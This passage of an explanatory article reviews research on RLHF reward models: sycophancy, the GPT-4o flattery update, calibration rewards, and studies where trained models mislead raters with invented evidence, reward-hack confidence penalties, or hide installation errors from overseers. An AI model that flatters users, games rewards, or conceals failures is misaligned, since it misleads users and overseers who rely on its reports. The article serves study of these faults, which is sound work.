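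A second test shows that removing the confidence directions can help one reward model and hurt another. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between that label and whether the model could answer the question. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose labels were already more informative. Anyone using the method therefore has to tune α for each reward model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

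### Agreeing with the user

Reward models can also learn to favor sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is different from a confident tone, since a model can agree hesitantly or contradict someone firmly. But raters can judge both agreement and tone without checking any facts.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from data Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features,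 but truthfulness also helped.

The researchers then presented 266 common misconceptions as users' opinions. Claude 2's preference model (another name for a reward model) scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", so this partly reflects a reasonable preference for replies that explain something. The agreeing reply usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions.

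The 45% figure is based on about 33 misconceptions, so its margin of error is around 17 percentage points. The hardest group also contains statements that are at least arguable, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", and the researchers acknowledge that some of the 266 may be true.

Five crowd workers per misconception then compared the agreeing replies with the full corrections. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had made the task unusually difficult. They told the model that wrote the agreeing replies to deceive people with subtle, convincing arguments, kept the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and asked the workers not to check facts. The study therefore shows how well non-experts resist skilled persuasion, but gives little evidence of how often people would prefer an ordinary assistant's mistakes. The task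 was easier than real use in one respect, though, because the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the best-of-N test. From 4,096 replies by the deceptive model, they kept the one that the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the kept reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always picks a truthful reply if there is one. Across all the misconceptions, selecting replies with the real preference model reduced sycophancy, so its scores favored truthful replies to some extent. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

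Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein and colleagues tested each model on questions it could answer, with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The models scored the user's wrong answer highest 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction didn't work here, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### How strong is the preference for agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta dispute the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They used a language model to grade how much the answers in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user.

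| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are modest, and agreement often won where the user was right, so a preference for agreement is not always a bias. But the many ties make the gaps look smaller than they are. Among pairs where one answer agreed more with the user, that answer won about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and the Arena data, and 52% in Community Alignment.

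The gap also depended on the raters and the topic. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, so its raters may have paid more attention to those differences. A developer can therefore change the signal by changing the raters and the instructions.

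Using a language model instead of people as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour agreement, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Instructions that stressed these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. With randomly chosen values, stressing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

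### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

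The checks before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version so the results could be compared, users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to test, and no automatic evaluation tracked it. The company launched because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

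The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it used the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well when tested on it. Only a measure from another source, such as the testers' impressions or a count of false claims the model endorsed, could have contradicted the test results.

Thumbs data differ from paid raters' choices in ways that matter here. A paid rater works through assigned requests written by someone else, usually compares several answers, and follows instructions that can put truthfulness first. A ChatGPT user rates one answer to their own question, without instructions, and only when they feel like it. The user knows better whether the answer met their need, but has a stake in hearing that they were right. OpenAI's account therefore supports a conclusion about user feedback but doesn't show how far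 paid raters share the problem. It also doesn't specify who or what produces the primary reward signal.

### Rewarding honest doubt

Developers can also build the reward so that doubt pays when it is justified. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained models to state a confidence with each answer and scored both. In its simplest form, their reward is

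R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it says 70%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. If the reward were c alone, it would earn 0.70 either way, so nothing would discourage overclaiming. The researchers report that ordinary training on correctness harmed calibration, while their version improved it and also raised accuracy.

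*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) later reported similar gains. After such training, most of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and reasoning accuracy did not fall. The preference-based reward models had encouraged the opposite, and this result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence.

If the penalty for miscalibration is too heavy, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the penalty, so that R = c − 2(q − c)². On a question where the model has a 40% chance of being right, an honest answer earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it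 can occur on practical datasets and gives conditions that rule it out. One safe scheme gives a fixed reward for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong one. The same rule makes "I can't tell" worthwhile for paid raters.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding a penalty of |q − c| to the usual reward, where q is the model's stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Unlike the similar-looking squared penalty, this encourages overclaiming. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.42 on average if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it states 100%.

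Even a well-designed reward may not teach a model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that before this kind of training, models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and the models rarely stated low confidence, so their stated confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Calibration error fell, but confidence did not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

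All these rewards also depend on knowing which answers are correct. Maths problems and exam questions come with an answer key, but *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* points out that most requests to a chatbot don't. An automatic fact-checker could check some of the other answers, but training would probably push a model towards false claims that the checker accepts.

Developers will probably keep using human preferences for open-ended requests and add calibration rewards where they have answer keys. OpenAI's account shows that combining signals can change a model's behaviour even when each one looks beneficial alone. The test with reworded answers should therefore use the total reward, weighted as it will be in training, because a preference model that penalises hedges can cancel out a calibration reward that favours them.

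## Testing whether training raises approval without raising correctness

A reward model's preference for unhedged answers matters most if the training ends up misleading people. To test this, researchers can have raters judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, and mark the same answers against a key. If approval and correctness both rise, the training improved the model, but if only approval rises, it taught the model to look right without being correct more often.

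### The arithmetic of the comparison

The researcher needs three percentages for each version of the model: correctness C (the share of answers that are right according to the key), approval A (the share that raters call right) and the error rate E (the share on which raters' judgments differ from the key).

These three figures also show which way the raters go wrong. Let FP be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and FN the share that are right but rejected. Answers that are both right and approved count towards A and towards C, so they cancel out in the difference, and A − C = FP − FN. The raters' errors consist of exactly these two groups, so E = FP + FN. It follows that

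FP = (E + A − C) / 2 and FN = (E − A + C) / 2.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, raters approve 60% of its answers, and their judgments disagree with the answer key on 30%. Then 20% of all answers are wrong but approved (FP), and 10% are correct but rejected (FN). If training raises approval to 70% and disagreement with the key to 40% while correctness stays at 50%, FP rises to 30% and FN stays at 10%, so the whole gain in approval comes from wrong answers.

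Dividing FP by the share of wrong answers gives the false positive rate, which rises from 20/50 = 40% to 30/50 = 60% in this example. The rate can rise even if the model has not become more persuasive. If training removes a model's crude mistakes, the remaining errors will be subtler on average, and raters will accept more of them. A fair comparison therefore uses only the questions that both versions got wrong. Detecting a rise of ten points on such questions takes nearly 400 judgements for each version, about as many as in the test of tone.

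### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran this comparison on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

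They started from Llama 2 7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs, and first trained each to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- For the questions, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Also for the questions, a task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 examples in which people had judged an answer together with an argument for it.
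- For the programs, a fixed rule gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The researchers chose the rule because raters in a pilot study checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's results correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. The programming experiment used only an imitation of human feedback during training.

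For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork and kept 35 after a trial with ten arguments, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, so the raters were more careful than an unscreened crowd. The raters judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They had 3 minutes to judge an argument, with the story on the screen, or 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

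### What the raters accepted

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong. The story questions had two options, so both versions chose the same wrong one and only their arguments differed.

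By these formulas, FP rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points with the general reward and FN fell by 1.9 points, so most of the gain in approval came from wrong answers. If correctness stayed exactly level in the other two experiments, FP rose by about 14 points for the programs and FN hardly changed, while with the task-specific reward FP rose by about 11 points and FN by about 5, so raters also rejected more right answers than before.

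After the models were trained, raters accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong arguments, compared with the half they would have accepted by guessing at random. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, argued consistently for wrong options, hid subtle causal errors, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests raters ran.

Lower effort by raters doesn't explain the result. For the arguments, they used the full three minutes with both versions. For the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result either. The evidence is weakest for the programs, where there were only ten raters and the rise in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

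The false positive rates are based on fewer than the full 250 questions because they count only wrong answers. The sample included 200 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong, in equal numbers, so both were wrong on about 100. With one judgement per question, the margin of error on the rise in each rate would be about 13 points, and the observed rises were 18 to 24 points.

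The way raters recorded their verdicts may have added to the effect. They rated their confidence that an answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so a rater who moved from "not sure" to 75% turned a rejection into an approval. For the programs, training mainly increased the number of wrong answers that raters marked at 75%. For the arguments, it increased the number they marked at 100%, which is harder to explain as a small shift near the cutoff.

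As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore made the answers so misleading.

The researchers also adapted a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect when it is producing a flawed program. The method had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the models trained here.

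### What the models could see

The most serious criticism of the study concerns the training, which happened before any rater saw an answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and re-ran part of the experiment. They posted their analysis on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and it later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog post track.

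They repeated the training with the general reward and, like Wen and colleagues, saw the reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. But their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting version that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of the questions. When the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always chooses B is right half of the time without reading the questions.

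Chandna and colleagues traced this to two features of the code. The code cut every story to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the model, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, the cut versions lacked the information needed to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. The code also gave the reward models only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

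Correctness had almost no room to rise on the story questions. If a model can answer 12% of the questions and has to guess on the rest, its accuracy can't go much above 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%, and the model started at about 52%. It might do a little better by guessing from the wording of the options, which may be how training on the answer key raised correctness. But the finding that approval rose without correctness was close to guaranteed for these questions, because training could raise only approval by much.

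The problem was milder in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for raters to read.

They then trained a new model with these changes:

- The model and the reward model both received the whole story.
- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which can't take in such long texts.
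- The model reasoned before choosing an option instead of afterwards.
- The reward model got new instructions, which included a system for marking quotations as genuine or unverified.

When the reward model had the information it needed, it helped the answering model to be right more often, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The training curves in the paper's appendix run from 36% to 70%. A start below 50% on two-option questions suggests that unfinished answers counted as wrong.

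In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Missing text alone therefore doesn't produce that pattern, although they attribute it entirely to the missing text. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat, when answers also look better without being better.

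Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings in their reanalysis, so they don't know whether people would have found the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing than before. They also didn't retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward. Each run with full stories used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, a lot for their academic budget.

### The reply, and what remains of the claim

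Wen and colleagues reply in the forum copy of the reanalysis, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that although the leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, many others don't. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They call the trained system a "model organism", a model built to study a fault under controlled conditions, and maintain that its deception was unintended because they never prompted it to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

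Using a reward model that lacked the full story is partly defensible. A 5,000-token story is about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes can't check much of it. But those raters could still search the story for a quotation, and the reward model could not. The human judges in an earlier study that inspired the design also lacked the full story, but according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

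The reply is less convincing about the text shown to the answering model. Cutting the story takes away the model's chance to answer correctly, so a persuasive guess becomes the best it can do, and this doesn't imitate any weakness in raters. The paper also says it studied a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention either choice. A reader noted on the forum copy that other papers cite the study as a natural example of misaligned behaviour, which it now can't be for the story questions.

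Screened, paid raters who didn't know which version they were reading accepted many more wrong answers from the model after its training than before. Even if the training was unusual, this shows that optimising against an imperfect reward can make answers more convincing to people who were not part of the training. The reward models had learned from other people's judgements, and the tricks that raised their scores also worked on the raters.

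These experiments are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. A developer who gives both models the relevant text may see accuracy rise, as it did in the repaired run. How often a real training run resembles the broken setup depends on how many of its requests ask for things that the model can't know and the reward model can't check. Some surely do, because people ask chatbots about obscure facts and recent events, but these experiments don't measure how many.

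The programming result is more reliable. Most problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues themselves say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. But it supports a narrower conclusion. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests wrote programs that passed easy tests, and raters who relied on such tests approved them. Not all of those programs were further from correct than the original model's. In one published example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the original's passed 58.3%.

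### Raters who see only part of what happened

A mathematical argument reaches a similar conclusion without depending on anyone's code. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who judge an AI system's work from an incomplete record, such as a log file. The rater sees an observation o and has to guess what really happened, s. If G(s) is the true value of what happened, the rater gives the work the score

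G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

which is the average value of every sequence of events s′ that could have produced o, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is (B). Ordinary RLHF treats these scores as the truth, so it trains the system to maximise how good its work looks.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer. It can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half of the time. A working package is worth 6 and a skipped one 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later and has to track down the cause.

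When the log shows nothing about the package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, they would value that log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −1.5 |
| Installs it normally | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
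| Installs it and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2.25 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors, because the rater rates that highest even though installing normally is best. The rater allows for the chance that an empty log hides a failure, but not enough. Training would stop favouring hiding them only if the rater thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time, because an empty log would then look worse than a visible error.

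Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the work more than before and the training score rises. An overly suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the system spends effort proving that it did well. For example, a silent package installation might be worth 6, or 5 if the agent also prints a long log that the user doesn't want. A rater who thinks silence means a skipped package 60% of the time values the silent installation at 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so training favours the long log. A chatbot that pads a correct answer with unneeded justifications may be doing something similar.

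Their theorem shows that if the behaviour raters score highest is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not score highest, the trained system must show at least one of these two faults. As in the approval test, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the one that looks best lowers the true value and raises the apparent value, so this difference grows, which requires overestimates to rise, underestimates to fall, or both. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the average overestimate is FP and the average underestimate is FN.

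The theorem doesn't show how large the effect is. It assumes that a given course of events always produces the same record, that the system learns from unlimited ratings, and that training finds the optimum. It also assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, based on what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues admit that this last assumption is unrealistic but consider it optimistic, since real raters have other weaknesses too. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but real raters can't be expected to do that.

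This theory assumes that the system sees everything and could always choose the honest option. In the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, the answering model usually couldn't, because it had not seen the relevant part of the story, so the theorem doesn't cover that experiment. The blind reward model is an extreme example of a judge with an incomplete record.

In theory, ratings can't always be fixed afterwards. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, no number of ratings can reveal which one the rater would prefer. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so ratings can't show how much the user would mind the hiding. Collecting more votes from people who can't check a claim has the same limit.

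Developers can still remove some of the problem if they know what raters believe when they see an incomplete record. Lang and colleagues built that knowledge into training for four small simulated cases in which the ordinary method had always failed to find the best behaviour. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify, so the researchers also mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full record. For chatbot answers, the expensive ratings would come from experts with time to check.

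### Tests on newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF on a different outcome, misleading language. It counts four kinds, which are empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). It also measures satisfaction as the share of answers that evaluators give the top rating of 5. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got that rating, "a 48% increase from the baseline". The starting share was about a third if that means 48 percentage points, or a little over half if it means a relative rise. All four kinds of misleading language became more common on a test set called Marketplace.

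These results agree with the human ratings from Wen and colleagues, but they don't include a correctness score for the same answers, so a rise in satisfaction could partly reflect better answers. An unverified claim can be true, and a model can give more correct answers while also using more empty rhetoric. The study is better evidence about the style that training rewards than about whether approval rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

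The repaired run by Chandna and colleagues is the closest test on a newer model, but it used Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. A larger model could show a weaker or stronger effect. It knows more, so an honest answer earns the reward more often and there is less to gain from bluffing, but it can also write a more convincing wrong answer when it doesn't know.

To separate these effects in a current model, a developer could sort the questions before training into those the model usually answers correctly and those it almost never does. If, after training, raters accept more wrong answers only in the second group, the model has learned to give convincing wrong answers to questions it can't answer. The developer can then reward it for answering "I don't know" to those questions, basing the reward on the answer key instead of raters' approval.

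## Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and both versions had already learned to answer questions. But a base model may not answer. Asked whether Rome or New York is further north, it may repeat the question or add a new one about Paris and Montreal. Raters will usually prefer the post-trained version, but that preference alone doesn't show that post-training made the model more knowledgeable or more honest.

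That conclusion can be wrong in two ways, because post-training changes tone, layout and length along with behaviour. The base model may have put Rome in the middle of a rambling reply, so the post-trained model gets credit for knowledge that was already there. Or both versions may answer "New York", and raters may credit the post-trained one with knowledge it still lacks because its answer is short and friendly.

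### Models trained to sound like ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained three base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT's public conversations. On 255 requests, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

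The researchers also gave the models standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving. Broad imitation improved none of the scores and lowered some. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Model size | Base model | After imitating ChatGPT broadly | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
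| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

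The 70% figure includes ties. The raters compared the imitations only with ChatGPT, not with the base models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much imitation raised a model's human score. The tests and the ratings used different questions, so the results can't show which errors raters overlooked. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from format, because the test counts only exact matches and the training taught the models to chat. There is still good evidence that the models came to look like ChatGPT without gaining its knowledge.

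### Which words post-training changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with its post-trained version token by token. They had the post-trained model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen.

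For Llama 2 7B, the token chosen by the post-trained model was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of the post-trained model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with refusals and safety warnings, and most came near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

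The small share of changed tokens can understate how much post-training changes an answer. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer change, 12 tokens are different, and a single one can make the answer wrong. The base model's predictions are also based on everything the post-trained model has written so far, so the two may match on the next word only because the earlier text has already settled the hard choice.

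Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models without any further training. They put three example answers in the prompt, written in the polished style of a chatbot, and a short description of a helpful assistant. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Llama 2 7B | Factuality | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 3.14 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.56 | 87 |
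| Base model, polished examples | 4.16 | 200 |
| Post-trained version | 4.26 | 247 |

The first three rows come from the same model, so its knowledge didn't change. Either the polished examples helped it use more of that knowledge, or GPT-4 gave well-presented answers higher marks for factuality. We can't tell which from the scores.

People also compared answers from base models prompted with polished examples to answers from their post-trained versions, on a sample of 100 requests. They called 71% of the pairs ties for Mistral 7B and 75% for Llama 2 70B, and chose the base model's answer more often in the rest. For these models, a better prompt therefore removed most of the difference that people could see. Lin and colleagues add that coding and maths may still need training.

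### When a change of style changes the answer

Later work shows that style and ability are harder to separate than those results suggest. Chen, Perin and colleagues (*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, 2025) kept a base model's internal layers fixed and retrained only the last step, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, to copy the post-trained model's choices. This training could change which words the model preferred but not how it processed the text.

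On Llama 2, this restyling alone recovered 58% of the gain from post-training on school maths problems and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. It could raise accuracy because a model that begins "To find the total cost" goes on to work step by step. In one problem, the base model added up the wrong numbers and answered $203. The restyled model set out the right sum but answered $894, and the post-trained model gave the correct total, $694. The last two totals differ by one digit, so a count of changed words would hardly reflect the error.

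How much a base model "knows" also depends on how much help it gets. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this precise by defining the complexity of a task for a given model as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given the model's weights θ.

The program can contain instructions, examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. On maths, translation and instruction following, base models could reach strong scores, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-trained versions reached the same scores with far shorter programs. Much of the ability was therefore present before post-training, but in a form ordinary users couldn't have reached.

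The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes post-training as drawing out what the base model can do, but argues that it changes more than style. Its example is the long step-by-step reasoning of recent models, which is both a style of writing and a way of solving problems. The 2023 findings are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model gains from post-training.

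### The writing style of newer models

Post-trained models still have a strong AI-like writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings of essays, stories and news articles, and matched the continuations for length. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. Some of the gap arose because the two kinds of model received their prompts in different formats. But when the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage points.

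They then removed the style from inside the post-trained model, much as Fein and colleagues removed hedging from reward models. They took the average difference between the two versions' internal activity and deleted that direction. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of the 11 models and by less than 10 points for three.

This produced three versions of each text, so the study comes the closest so far to separating style from substance. A language model judge scored the post-trained texts 1.69 points above the base texts for fluency and 2.82 points above them for relevance. Removing the style direction reduced these leads to 0.81 and 2.22. The post-trained models kept about half of their advantage in fluency and nearly four fifths in relevance, which suggests that post-training also taught them to stick to the task. Human raters agreed with the judge about which version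 was better in each pairing, but they made only 60 comparisons.

Anand and colleagues did not check individual claims. Deleting the direction can change more than style, since some of the altered texts lost detail or coherence. The experiment also starts from the post-trained model, so it does not show how raters would judge the base model's content if it were better written.

Base models also write differently from humans. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 base and post-trained models with human writing on 24 features, and every model differed on at least 15 of them. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that some prompts make a base model give the same repetitive answers as a post-trained one, and that post-training amplifies a tendency the base model already has. Researchers should therefore report the exact prompt they used with the base model, because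 another prompt could change its style and its win rate.

### Rewriting the base model's answers

A better comparison adds a third version, the base model's answer rewritten in the post-trained model's style with its claims unchanged. If raters still prefer the post-trained answer to this rewrite, they are responding to something other than presentation.

1. Choose questions with answers that someone can check. Give the base model a few plain examples of questions and answers so that it responds at all, and use the post-trained model as its users would. Report the base model's failures to answer separately, since no rewriting can turn them into answers.
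2. Have a different model or a human writer restyle each base answer. The rewriter should see samples of the post-trained model's answers to other questions, so that it can copy their manner but not their facts.
3. Split all three versions into single claims. Experts who don't know which version a claim comes from then check each one.
4. Show raters two versions at a time, in random order, with equal numbers of all three pairings. No rater should see the same question twice.
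5. Compare the win rates with each other and with the results of the fact-check.

The rewriter has to start from a finished answer so that the claims stay the same. Asking the base model to write in the post-trained style, as Lin and colleagues did, would be easier, but Chen and colleagues found that changing the style can change the answer itself.

People should compare the two models' answers, because the purpose is to learn what human raters reward. Model judges can also be unreliable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) found that post-trained models with 7 billion parameters, used as judges of short stories, no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Larger judges may do better.

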